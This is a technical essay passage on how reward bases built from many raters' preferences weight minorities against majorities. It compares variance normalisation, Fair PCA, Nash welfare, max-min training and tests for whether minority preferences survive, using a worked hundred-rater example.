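If only the ratios within a person are reliable, one response is to give everybody the same overall size. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend a version of this idea. Their main subject is a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh theories that measure value in different units, but they expect the arguments to apply to people's preferences as well. They call the aim the principle of equal say, and argue that the best way to meet it is to equalise variances. For each person $i$, take the reward $r_i(y)$ of every option $y$, subtract that person's mean $m_i$ and divide by that person's standard deviation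 $s_i$:

$$z_i(y) = \frac{r_i(y) - m_i}{s_i}$$

Then add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

Equal say fixes the variance of each person's scores across options, which is the spread along each row in a table with one row per rater and one column per response. Variance weighting depends on how the rows differ from each other, so an argument for equal say doesn't support variance weighting, even though both use the word "variance". For the hundred raters, equal say would remove $b$ from the comparison and leave only the number of people on each feature, with a drawback worked out in the next section.

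The paper illustrates the method with three theories and two options. The same numbers work for three people.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Normalised A | Normalised B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second person | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Third person | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | −1 | 1 |

B wins on both raw and normalised totals. Without the first person, the raw totals would favour A by 7 to 5, because the third person's gap is three times as large as the second's, but the normalised totals would tie. Normalising gives each person one vote when there are only two options, but with more options, the relative strength of each person's preferences still matters. Someone who values three options at 10, 9 and 0 has normalised values of 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, and so has most influence on whether the group avoids the last one.

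A simpler rule would set everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0. The paper rejects it with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door only by lying. The rule makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so the second theory outweighs the first and she should not lie. Normalising by variance does better because it takes account of all the options in between. The theory that forbids lying rates nearly every option as either best or worst, which gives it a large variance, so normalising shrinks the gap between the two ratings.

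The paper then gives two proofs. In the first, each person's values for $n$ options are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. People who are indifferent between all options lie on a straight line, because all their coordinates are equal, and they have no influence on the decision. The paper measures a person's say by their distance from that line. The shortest path meets the line at the person's mean, so the distance is

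$$\sqrt{\sum_{y} \left(r_i(y) - m_i\right)^2}$$

This distance is the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on the number of options, so giving everyone the same distance gives everyone the same variance.

The proof depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. By the same reasoning, adding up absolute differences instead would equalise the average distance from the median, and using only the largest difference would equalise the range, which is the rule that failed in Sophie's case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that ordinary distance isn't obviously right, although it is the only measure in this family that treats all directions alike.

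The second proof uses voting power. If nothing is known about what everybody else prefers, and one person gets a tiny amount of extra weight, the chance that this reverses a close result between two options is proportional to the gap between that person's values for them. If the result is reversed, the person gains that same gap, so their expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Adding this up over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance of the person's values, so everyone gets the same expected gain only if everyone has the same variance. The proof assumes that the uncertainty about other people's preferences is symmetric across options, and that the decision and the gain use the same units. If only the chance of changing the result counts, the method equalises the average absolute difference between options instead.

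Intensity counts twice here, as it did when responses varied by degrees, because it affects both how far a preference moves the outcome and how much that movement is worth. Equal say uses the square of intensity to set the same allowance for everybody, whereas PCA gives people with a larger square more influence on the basis.

One objection to normalising is that some people really do have more at stake. It would give the screen-reader user's preferences the same weight as someone else's mild taste for short answers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this objection for moral theories, where it is serious because fairness is owed to people rather than theories. The principle therefore seems better suited to raters. They also separate three claims that a defender might make: that people's preferences really have equal spread, that fairness requires treating them as equal even if they don't,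 or that there is no fact of the matter and some convention is needed. The second claim could justify limiting what philosophers call a utility monster, a person whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise decide everything. For a reward basis, the first claim is hard to believe, while the other two are reasonable. The paper compares ways of normalising but doesn't settle whether normalising is better than other approaches, and neither do these arguments.

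The result also depends on which options count and how often. If a rater cares only about code, their preferences vary little over a set of prompts about politics, so normalising over that set would inflate any small preferences they have there. The developer can normalise once over all prompts or separately for each decision. Normalising separately is easier but can produce a cycle. Adapting the paper's example to ten jurors, suppose four rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. When the jury compares two options at a time, B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. Normalising once over all prompts avoids this and lets some decisions matter more to a person than others, but it requires knowing how all possible responses are distributed, which nobody knows exactly.

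A completely indifferent person's values have a standard deviation of zero, so the paper does not rescale them. But a real rater's estimated standard deviation is rarely exactly zero, and dividing by a tiny one gives estimation noise as much weight as another rater's preferences.

### The same dispute over well-being indices

People who build well-being indices have argued for decades about whether data can set the weights. Decancq and Lugo sort the approaches into three classes. Data-driven weights depend only on how income, health and so on are distributed in the population. Normative weights depend only on someone's judgement of how much each matters, as when researchers weight everything equally or ask experts. Hybrid weights combine the distribution with what the people concerned say they value. Variance weighting belongs to the data-driven class because, although its data are preferences,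 nobody has said which disagreements a model ought to keep.

PCA helps guard these indices against double counting. Indicators often overlap, and an index that adds up overlapping indicators counts the same thing several times. Decancq and Lugo cite a correlation of about 0.8 between the components of the Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of income, health and education. PCA combines such indicators into uncorrelated components. A reward basis benefits in the same way. If raters who like short answers also like plain words and few headings, one direction can cover most of all three tastes, so the basis doesn't need a separate direction for each.

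The case against using explained variance to set weights starts from David Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply statements about what ought to be. The fact that two things vary together doesn't show how much either matters. PCA gives low weights to indicators that correlate poorly with the rest, but Decancq and Lugo point out that one reason to look beyond income is that important parts of life don't correlate with it. They also report that the weights are hard to explain to policymakers and can change from one edition of an index to the next, which makes scores from different years incomparable. They quote Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

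Mazziotta and Pareto (2019), in *Use and Misuse of PCA for Measuring Well-Being*, add that PCA implicitly assumes a reflective model, in which the indicators are all effects of one underlying thing, as several thermometer readings are effects of one fever. Income and health are parts of well-being rather than effects of it, so an index that omits either one misses part of what it should measure. Similarly, wanting answers to respect a religious rule isn't a noisy measure of some more common preference, so keeping the common preference in the basis doesn't make up for dropping the religious one.

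When a reward basis is too small to represent every preference, the choice of basis determines whose preferences the model can act on. The developer is responsible for that result even if an algorithm produced it. A defender could reply that Hume's point doesn't apply because a basis merely describes raters, while an index is used to judge how well people live. That reply would be right if the basis could represent every preference.

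The problem with normative weights is deciding whose judgement to use. Decancq and Lugo call the result paternalism, because people are measured by values they don't hold. Equal weights don't avoid this, since they also make some things worth more than others. The Human Development Index weights its three components equally, which values a year of life so differently between countries that few people would defend the ratio if someone proposed it openly. In the version Decancq and Lugo discuss, an extra year of life was worth nearly \$7,000 of income per person in Belgium and about \$300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

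They therefore recommend judging any set of weights by the trade-offs it implies. *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (2008), an earlier version of the survey, also recommends that weights be explicit enough for public scrutiny and respect people's own preferences. When a reward basis is chosen by explained variance, one rater with a fitted reward of 10 counts as much as a hundred raters with a fitted reward of 1. A developer who keeps variance weighting should be willing to publish and defend that trade-off.

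The hybrid approaches offer a method that reward learning has hardly used. Björn Halleröd's deprivation index weights each item by the share of the population that considers it a necessity, whether or not they have it themselves. Decancq and Lugo cite Belgian evidence that people can distinguish reasonably well between what they own and what everyone should be able to afford. A developer could similarly ask all hundred raters which disagreements a model should be able to accommodate. The ninety are indifferent to the second feature in their own answers, but many of them may think that a model should respect its users' religious rules. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this because raters report only their own preferences. The survey would take extra work, and a hostile majority could use it to exclude a small group.

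Before arguing about weights, a developer should check whether changing them changes the basis much. Decancq and Lugo describe a comparison of 329 American metropolitan areas in which, depending on the weights, 134 could come first, 150 could come last, and 59 could do either. In another study, of deprivation in European countries, different weights had only a limited effect on the ranking. If every proposed weighting gives nearly the same basis, the developer can leave the moral question open.

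### What each kind of pluralism asks of a basis

Developers often say they use a reward basis to make a model pluralistic. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, each of which treats group size differently.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | How group size counts |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present every reasonable answer to a question | Enough support can qualify a view, and more adds nothing |
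| Distributional | Give each answer as often as a chosen population would | In proportion |
| Steerable | Faithfully follow whichever perspective it is given, from an agreed list | Not at all, once a perspective is on the list |

None of the three definitions includes how strongly people hold their views. A developer who uses any of them to justify a basis therefore needs a separate argument for counting intensity.

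Under Overton pluralism, a response should include every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. They suggest that developers could set a minimum level of support. If the threshold is 5%, the ten raters' view qualifies and has the same claim to appear as a view held by ninety. The basis therefore has to distinguish every view that passes, including views that explain little variance. If the threshold is too low, fringe claims get false balance.

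Distributional pluralism comes closest to weighting opinions by how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues list a limitation of this, which is that the model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. A basis can also match the population's overall distribution while failing the people it leaves out. With $b = 1$, the rank-1 basis for the hundred raters correctly predicts that 52% of all choices go to the answer with more of the second feature, even though it is wrong about the ten. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts 50% overall. They conclude that anyone who claims pluralism has to say whose preferences the model is compared with, and that evidence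 for a whole population doesn't establish anything about its parts.

Steerable pluralism fits most reward bases best, because the raters' weights steer a shared model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation and personalised reward models under this heading. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a neighbouring problem, since predicting one user's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. A developer can support a claim about personalisation with good average accuracy for individual users, but to claim steerability they need to list the perspectives and test the model on each one. The model can fail for one perspective because a single direction is missing, however much variance the basis explains. Sorensen and colleagues note that the choice of perspectives can be arbitrary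 and that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes.

### The case for leaving variance weighting alone

Suppose a model gives each person separate answers and the developer stores the population's average separately. The average then covers what people have in common, and the basis is needed only for their differences. If answers vary by degrees, the calculation above shows that PCA gives the highest total benefit of any basis with the same number of directions. Nobody has to label groups or decide whose tastes deserve protection, and a small group with strong tastes gets more weight than it would in a head count. Under any other basis of that rank, some people lose more than others gain, so a developer who departs from PCA should be able to say why that loss is worth accepting.

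A weaker version of this defence appeals to neutrality, on the grounds that an automatic rule leaves no room for favouritism. That doesn't hold up, because the developer has already influenced the result by choosing the feature scales, the prompts and the raters. The argument from total benefit doesn't need neutrality, but it does need all of the following to be true:

1. People receive separate answers. If a jury or a single shared model uses the basis, one person's reward affects what others get, and the calculation no longer applies.
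2. Answers can move by degrees along the features, and a unit of movement costs the same on each. If the choices are closer to yes or no, benefits grow linearly with intensity.
3. A fitted reward measures benefit in the same unit for everybody, instead of reflecting careful reading, scale use or exaggeration.
4. The raters and prompts match the people who will use the model and what they will ask it.
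5. What the basis leaves out is a matter of taste, and the developer has provided for rights and needs in some other way.

Tastes in length and tone probably come closest to meeting these conditions. Even for these tastes, the third condition is the hardest to show, because comparisons alone can't distinguish how much a rater cares from how consistently they choose. If only the third fails, a developer can change how intensity counts and still let larger groups count for more. If the fifth fails, reweighting intensity won't reliably help, because a right or a need can belong to a single rater whose choices look no stronger than anyone else's.

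## Choosing a correction and measuring its cost

A developer who finds that one of these conditions fails can correct the basis, but every correction replaces PCA's weights with others that also have to be justified. The corrections can be compared using the hundred-rater example at rank 1, with $b = 1$. Ordinary PCA keeps length in this case, so the squared error is 0.01 for each of the ninety raters and 0.81 for each of the ten, with an average of 0.09.

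### A higher rank

Adding a second direction to the basis removes all the error, because the hundred raters differ on only two features. Choosing a higher rank reflects a judgement that nobody's preferences should be left out of the basis to make room for somebody else's, and that everyone should share the added difficulty of estimating one more weight per rater from the same number of comparisons.

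Suppose the two responses in a comparison always differ by one unit on both features. By the usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression, estimating a weight from $n$ comparisons adds a squared error of about $5.1/n$. Leaving out the second feature adds an average squared error of 0.09 per rater, so including a direction for it reduces the average error once each rater makes more than about 57 comparisons. The ten raters benefit after about seven comparisons each, while the ninety need about 500 because leaving the feature out adds almost no error for them. A penalty that pulls uncertain weights towards the average can lower these numbers, but LoRe's version of PRISM has fewer than four comparisons per person.

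A higher rank also doesn't change the order in which directions enter the basis. In the committee example, where ninety raters had ten disputes among themselves, the ten raters' feature came eleventh, so raising $K$ from 5 to 10 would still have left it out.

### Equal weight per rater

If each person should count equally, one option is to average within each rater's data, as LoRe does. This prevents people who give a lot of data from outweighing those who give little. A minority may give a lot of data or a little, so averaging can lower or raise its weight.

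Another procedure also removes intensity, in line with the principle of equal say:

1. Score the same large set of responses with each rater's estimated reward function.
2. Rescale each rater's reward vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. Add a small constant to the standard deviation first, so that nearly indifferent raters don't contribute inflated noise.
3. Recalculate the population's average from the rescaled vectors, subtract it, and run PCA.

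Rescaling has to come before centring, because the population's average itself depends on $b$.

If responses vary equally on both features, the hundred raters' variances after rescaling are 0.90 for length and 0.09 for the second feature, whatever the value of $b$. The drawback of equal say is that it can exclude small groups. At $b = 4$, ordinary PCA gave the ten raters the only place in the basis, and rescaling takes it away. That is the intended result if their large $b$ came from careful reading or exaggeration, but if it came from need, the correction has removed the only way their preference could enter the basis.

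Rescaling can also help a small group. When the second feature differed in only 2% of response pairs, length led by 250 to one. The ten members' scores rarely vary on such prompts, so dividing those scores by their small standard deviation enlarges them. If the developer then measures disagreements by their effect on responses, length leads by only ten to one.

### Equal weight per group

A developer who thinks groups deserve equal treatment, whatever their size, can divide each group's total by its number of members. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020) do this in all the experiments in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*. With the hundred raters, each person in the group of ten then counts as much as nine people in the group of ninety.

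Weighting the groups equally still does not put the ten first. It moves the average on the second feature from 0.1 to 0.5, halfway between the groups, and the variance is then 0.50 on length and 0.25 on the second feature. It does lower the intensity the ten need to come first, from 3.16 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

The new average can change the raters' errors even when the basis still contains only length. If the model also uses this average for preferences that the basis leaves out, everyone gets 0.5 on the second feature. The squared error is then 0.25 for all hundred raters, which is lower than before for the ten and higher for the ninety. If the model keeps the original average for those preferences, the errors stay at 0.01 for the ninety and 0.81 for the ten.

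### Fair PCA

Fair PCA, which Samadi and colleagues introduced, compares how much each group gives up by sharing a basis. A group's loss is its squared error under the shared basis minus its squared error under the best basis of the same rank for that group alone. For groups $A$ and $B$, write $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ for their best rank-$K$ approximations and $V$ for the shared directions. Fair PCA solves

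$$\min_{V^\top V = I}\ \max\left\{\frac{\lVert A - AVV^\top\rVert^2 - \lVert A - \hat A\rVert^2}{|A|},\ \frac{\lVert B - BVV^\top\rVert^2 - \lVert B - \hat B\rVert^2}{|B|}\right\}$$

This correction reflects the judgement that no group should give up more than another. It subtracts each group's best achievable error because some groups are hard to summarise. If one group's tastes vary equally in every direction, no single direction serves it better than any other. A rule that minimised the worst raw error could then increase the other group's error without reducing this one's.

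Samadi and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, both have the same average loss at the optimum. The proof relies on the fact that if no small change to the basis lowers a single group's error, the basis is already the best one for that group. If the ninety had the larger loss at the optimum, some small rotation would reduce it while keeping the ten's loss below it, so the basis couldn't have been optimal.

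For the hundred raters, let $s$ be the squared component of the single direction on the second feature, so that $s = 0$ is pure length and $s = 1$ is the pure second feature. Measured from the population's average, the extra loss is $0.99s$ for each of the ninety and $0.81(1-s)$ for each of the ten. These are equal at $s = 0.45$, where both are about 0.45. The average squared error rises fivefold, from 0.09 at $s = 0$ to about 0.45.

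For any direction between the two features, each unit of squared error removed for the ten raters adds 11 units in total for the other ninety. The trade-off is worse for smaller groups. If the group made up 1% of raters instead of 10%, Fair PCA would choose $s = 0.495$, giving that 1% about half the direction, and the average error would rise from about 0.01 to 0.495.

Samadi and colleagues' experiments show a milder conflict. In their photographs of faces, which have 1,764 pixels each, the gap between PCA's errors for women and men at 20 dimensions was up to about 10% of the total error. Most of the error with so few dimensions is unavoidable for either sex, so losses show the effect of sharing a projection more clearly. Tantipongpipat and colleagues report that women's loss under PCA was about five to ten times men's. Fair PCA reduced women's loss and increased men's, giving both a common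 loss roughly midway between the two.

In bank records of credit-card customers, PCA also represented people with less education worse than those with more. Fair PCA again gave both groups the same loss, between their two losses under PCA. Keeping all 21 dimensions of the data reduced both groups' errors to zero. Faces and bank records are only indirect evidence about preferences, but they show that the problem can arise between groups less different than the ninety and the ten.

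### What the extra dimension buys

Fair PCA has no simple formula. Samadi and colleagues make it computable by allowing the basis to keep part of a direction. Each direction gets a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to at most $K$. The search then becomes a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. A further step leaves at most two directions partly kept. With two groups, the result has at most $K + 1$ directions, and its worst loss is no higher than the best possible with $K$. With $k$ groups, the limit is $K + k - 1$ directions.

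The extra dimension doesn't by itself help the smaller group. For the hundred raters, the method can return 0.55 of length and 0.45 of the second feature, which uses two dimensions and still leaves everyone with a loss of 0.45. A developer with room for two dimensions should keep both features in full and fit the raters' weights freely, which removes all the error.

Tantipongpipat and colleagues later showed that two groups need no extra dimension. For $k$ groups they lowered the number to at most

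$$\left\lfloor \sqrt{2k + \tfrac14} - \tfrac32 \right\rfloor$$

Ten groups therefore need at most three extra directions, compared with nine under the earlier result. On the credit data, split into four and then six groups, almost every solution needed no extra directions. Solving the problem exactly is still computationally hard when the number of groups can grow, even for a single direction.

A practical version runs ordinary PCA repeatedly, starting with equal group weights and raising the weight of the worst-off group after each run. Samadi and colleagues report that 10 to 20 rounds were enough in their tests.

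### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the groups' retained variances instead of adding them. With $m_g$ members in group $g$, whose deviations form the matrix $A_g$, the developer solves

$$\max_{V^\top V = I}\ \prod_{g} \frac{\lVert A_g V\rVert^2}{m_g}$$

Under this rule, doubling what one group retains justifies at most halving what another retains. If any group retains nothing, the product is zero, so no group gets shut out completely. Choosing this rule means judging that proportional gains matter and that every group should get something.

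Tantipongpipat and colleagues place the rule in a family of objectives that raise each group's retained variance to a power $q$, add up the results and take the $q$-th root. Ordinary PCA has $q = 1$, Nash welfare is the limit as $q$ approaches 0, and maximising the worst-off group's variance is the limit as $q$ approaches minus infinity. On the credit data, ordinary PCA scored about 10% below the corrected methods on Nash welfare. Solutions that optimised Nash welfare also did well on losses, and vice versa.

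For the hundred raters, maximizing Nash welfare gives $s = 0.505$ and preserves about half of each group's variation. A developer who thinks group size should still count can raise each group's term to the power of its population share. This gives $s = 0.101$ and preserves about 90% of the variation in the group of ninety and about 10% in the group of ten.

Applying the product to individual raters gives almost the same answer, $s = 0.099$, and needs no group labels. However, a rater whose estimated deviation is close to zero would have far too much influence, so the developer should add a small constant to each rater's retained variance before multiplying. Tantipongpipat and colleagues do the same for groups to keep the calculation stable.

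| Correction | Ninety retain | Ten retain | Error, ninety | Error, ten | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or equal weight per rater | 99% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Equal weight per group, new average | 80% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fair PCA | 55% | 45% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Nash welfare | 50% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare, weighted by share | 89% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
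| Second direction | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retained shares for equal group weights use deviations from the new average. The errors in the last row leave out the noise from estimating an extra weight.

### Size and intensity come apart

Fair PCA stops a group's small size from counting against it, but the strength of its preference still matters because losses are in squared reward units. The next table shows how $s$, the part of the direction that goes to the ten's feature, changes as their preference gets stronger. It includes the rule that maximises the smallest retained variance per member, because Tantipongpipat and colleagues also call that rule Fair PCA.

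| Rule | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair PCA, smallest worst loss | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Fair PCA, largest worst variance | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Nash welfare | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Nash welfare, weighted by share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

At $b = 4$, the two rules called Fair PCA give nearly opposite answers. Minimising the worst loss favours the ten, because people with large rewards can lose more. Maximising the worst variance favours the ninety, because even a small part of the direction gives the ten a large variance. A developer who says only that a basis uses Fair PCA hasn't said whether strong preferences help or hurt a group.

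Nash welfare depends much less on intensity, because multiplying a group's variance by a constant multiplies every candidate's score by the same constant. The small rise in the table comes from centring, since a larger $b$ also moves the population's average away from the ninety.

### Preferences that nobody holds

The squared errors hide a problem with directions that compromise between groups. At rank 1, each rater has only one adjustable number, so anyone who moves along the direction moves on both features at once. With the Fair PCA direction and $b = 1$, the model gives the hundred raters these rewards:

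| Raters | True length | Model's length | True second feature | Model's second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who prefer long | +1 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.55 |
| 45 who prefer short | −1 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.44 |
| The ten | 0 | +0.45 | 1 | +0.51 |

The model predicts that 45 people dislike the second feature, although nobody in the example does. If two answers have the same length, it predicts that those raters will choose the one with an extra unit of the second feature only 39% of the time. The model also gives the ten nearly the same reward function as the raters who prefer long answers. If the second feature is respect for a religious rule, people who like short answers get answers that respect it less, and the believers get longer answers than they asked for.

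A mirror-image direction has the same losses but links the second feature with short answers. Fair PCA's objective doesn't favor either direction, so which camp gets confused with the ten is arbitrary. The share-weighted version of Nash welfare mixes the features less, but it still assigns people tastes they don't have.

Ordinary PCA at $b = 1$ gives everyone the average on the second feature. This is wrong for the ten, but it doesn't assign anyone a dislike they don't have. For a safety-relevant preference, a developer may reasonably prefer this visible omission to a compromise with lower average loss. Keeping two whole directions avoids both problems.

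### When group labels fail

Equal group weights, Fair PCA and the group version of Nash welfare all depend on the developer's labels. Suppose the developer has recorded only sex, and that the ten and each camp on length are half men and half women. Men and women then have the same mixture of preferences. PCA keeps length, and both sexes have a loss of zero. Someone auditing by sex would therefore find perfect fairness, even though the ten retain nothing.

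Finer labels for annotators help only if they match how the annotators' preferences differ. Halpern and colleagues point out that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences. Annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very fine groups may provide too little data for training.

People can also disagree about how to divide people into groups. If the developer treats the ninety as two groups, one for each side of the dispute about length, unweighted Nash welfare multiplies three terms instead of two. The ten's share of the direction then falls from about a half to a third, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results and test a few reasonable alternatives.

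Uncertain group membership is easier to handle, because Tantipongpipat and colleagues define groups as weightings of the data, which lets one rater belong partly to several groups. If nobody knows which distinction between raters matters, this doesn't help, and the version of Nash welfare that treats each rater separately is more useful.

### What the 2025 methods change

Two papers from 2025 make Fair PCA faster, but both need care with reward vectors.

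With the earlier methods, the best fair basis of rank 3 may not contain the best one of rank 2. A developer who changes $K$ therefore has to start again, and may lose a direction from the smaller basis. In *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025) choose one direction at a time. Each new direction minimises the largest gap, across groups, between the variance a group retains and the most it could retain with any single direction. They then remove that direction from every group's data and repeat. Directions already in the basis stay there as $K$ grows.

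With two groups, the method finds each direction exactly and gives both groups the same total loss, counted one direction at a time. On a criminal-justice dataset with 189 features, finding eight directions took 0.7 seconds, compared with 143 seconds for the semidefinite program. With more than two groups, the method is approximate, but the measured gaps from optimality were small.

Matakos and colleagues centre each group separately, which can defeat the correction because it removes every preference that a group's members share. The ten all have the same reward vector, so subtracting their own average leaves no variation. The method then keeps length, and the calculated loss is zero for both groups, even though the ten's shared preference was the reason for the correction. A developer should subtract the population's average instead.

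Rathore and Manwani (2025), in *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition*, look for one set of directions along which the features are uncorrelated within both groups. On an obesity dataset, their method took 12.5 seconds, compared with 514 seconds for the algorithm of Samadi and colleagues. Their proof that the two groups have equal losses covers only the case where every direction is kept, when both losses are zero. For the hundred raters, the method finds length and the second feature, and we still have to choose one of them for a rank-1 basis.

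Rathore and Manwani also measure fairness by how close the two groups' averages are after projection. That makes sense for hiding group membership, but a reward basis has to preserve differences between groups. A basis that keeps only length gets a perfect score on this measure because it drops what sets the ten apart, which leaves them with the same average as the ninety.

Their results do give an idea of how much error the older Fair PCA adds on real data. With men and women as the groups and one direction, its total error on law-school records was 18.65, against 17.64 for ordinary PCA, an increase of 6%. With five directions, the errors were 0.88 and 0.65, an increase of 35%. On a diabetes dataset, the difference was close to zero with either one or five directions. The fivefold increase for the hundred raters is therefore extreme, probably because their two groups have almost no variation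 in common.

### Several complete reward functions

A developer can also train a small set of complete reward functions instead of a single basis, such as the pairwise-calibrated sets of Halpern and colleagues. These sets are based on the judgement that each person's choices should count once, however strong their preferences, and that the mix of models should match the mix of opinions. A reward function for the ten can value the second feature without also favouring long answers, so this approach avoids the mixing of features that a rank-1 compromise forces.

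Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even with one prompt and exact knowledge of how annotators split on every pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set in stages. They train each new reward model on the current set's calibration error, then add it to the set with its own weight. In their experiments, these sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. A developer can show users answers from several of the models, let each user pick a model, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight.

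Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a minority has a function of its own, because many different mixtures of people produce the same shares. The average squared error that the developer permits can also be large enough to leave out a small group. If the hundred raters always follow their preferences and split evenly when indifferent, a set that represents only the ninety is off by at most five percentage points on any pair, so an error limit of 0.0025 would still allow that set.

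### Max-min training

Sometimes a developer needs one model for everyone and wants it to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. The method that *MaxMin-RLHF* proposed makes this correction while training the language model. It learns a reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$ and looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

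The last term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Group size doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how well the developer can estimate $r_u$.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested this by repeating an experiment with film reviews, in which the majority prefers positive reviews and the minority prefers concise ones. They varied the minority's share from 1% to 20%. As the share shrank, the model served the minority worse and fell well short of a model trained on the true rewards. The two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%. So a rule meant to protect the worst-off group works least well when that group is rare, because it relies on a poor estimate of the group's reward function.

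Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, is a reward basis learned from everyone's data, with one set of mixing weights per group. The bound on a group's estimation error then shrinks with the square root of all the data, rather than of that group's data alone, as it does with separate reward models. For a group that provides 1% of the comparisons, this makes the bound about ten times smaller, apart from constants and a penalty term. Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in win rate over the original method on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue tasks.

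The proof assumes that $K$ basis functions can reproduce every group's true reward. If they can't, the shared functions may omit a rare group's preference, because every comparison counts equally in training. The max-min step can't restore an omitted preference. Each group also has only one reward function, so the ninety would appear indifferent to length because their two camps' preferences cancel out.

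Max-min training also needs reward levels that developers can compare between groups, and people's choices don't reveal these levels. Suppose half of the original model's answers have the second feature. If the developer scores the feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the ten start with an average reward of 0.5. The ninety, who appear indifferent to everything, are worst off at 0. No answer can raise their reward, so training leaves the model unchanged. If the developer instead scores the feature as 0 when present and −1 when absent, the ten start at −0.5. They are now the worst off, so training moves the model towards what they want. The ten make the same choices under both scorings. A developer should set a common zero point before training, such as each group's average reward under the original model, and be able to defend it.

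### Matching the correction to the judgement

| If the developer thinks that... | Suitable correction | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| nobody should lose a place to others, and everyone can share the cost | Higher rank | More comparisons per rater |
| each person should count once, however strong their preferences look | Equal weight per rater, with rescaled rewards | Small groups lose the advantage of strong preferences |
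| groups should count equally, and strong preferences should still count for more | Equal weight per group | Needs labels, and can still drop a group |
| no group should give up more than another by sharing a basis | Fair PCA, smallest worst loss | Needs labels, can be expensive for the majority, and can invent preferences |
| proportional gains matter, and every group should get something | Nash welfare | Depends on how the developer divides the groups |
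| influence should follow numbers, but nobody should be shut out | Nash welfare, weighted by share or applied to each rater | Very small groups get very little |
| the mix of models should match the mix of opinions | Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Small groups can disappear within the permitted error |
| one shared model should serve the worst-off group | Max-min training, with shared functions if the group is rare | Needs labels and comparable reward levels |
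| a right or a need holds however few people have it | A fixed rule or a reserved direction | Someone has to identify the right or need |

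## Testing whether a minority's preferences survive

The corrections above assume that the developer knows each rater's reward vector. In practice, the developer estimates these vectors from a few inconsistent choices, so a fitted basis may lose a preference that it should include in theory. A tester can check for this loss in three steps of increasing effort: calculate each group's retained share, measure how well the model predicts the group's choices at each rank, and plant an artificial preference to see whether the method recovers it.

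### Retained share on fresh comparisons

The tester should calculate retained shares from comparisons that were not used to fit the basis. Fitting captures some of the noise in the minority's comparisons, so shares calculated from the same comparisons would overstate how well the basis represents the minority.

Noise can also make the retained share far too low. In the hundred-rater example, each of the ten has a squared deviation of 0.81. If each of 4,096 estimated weights has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise adds about 41 to that. Almost all of the noise lies outside a small basis, so the retained share would be about 2% even if the basis fully contained the ten's preference.

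To avoid this, split each rater's fresh comparisons into two halves, estimate a deviation from each half ($d_i'$ and $d_i''$), and calculate for group $A$

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} (V^\top d_i')^\top (V^\top d_i'')}{\sum_{i \in A} d_i'^\top d_i''}$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to about zero. For ten raters with noise of 0.1 in each half, the remaining error in the average squared deviation is about 0.2, which is still large compared with 0.81.

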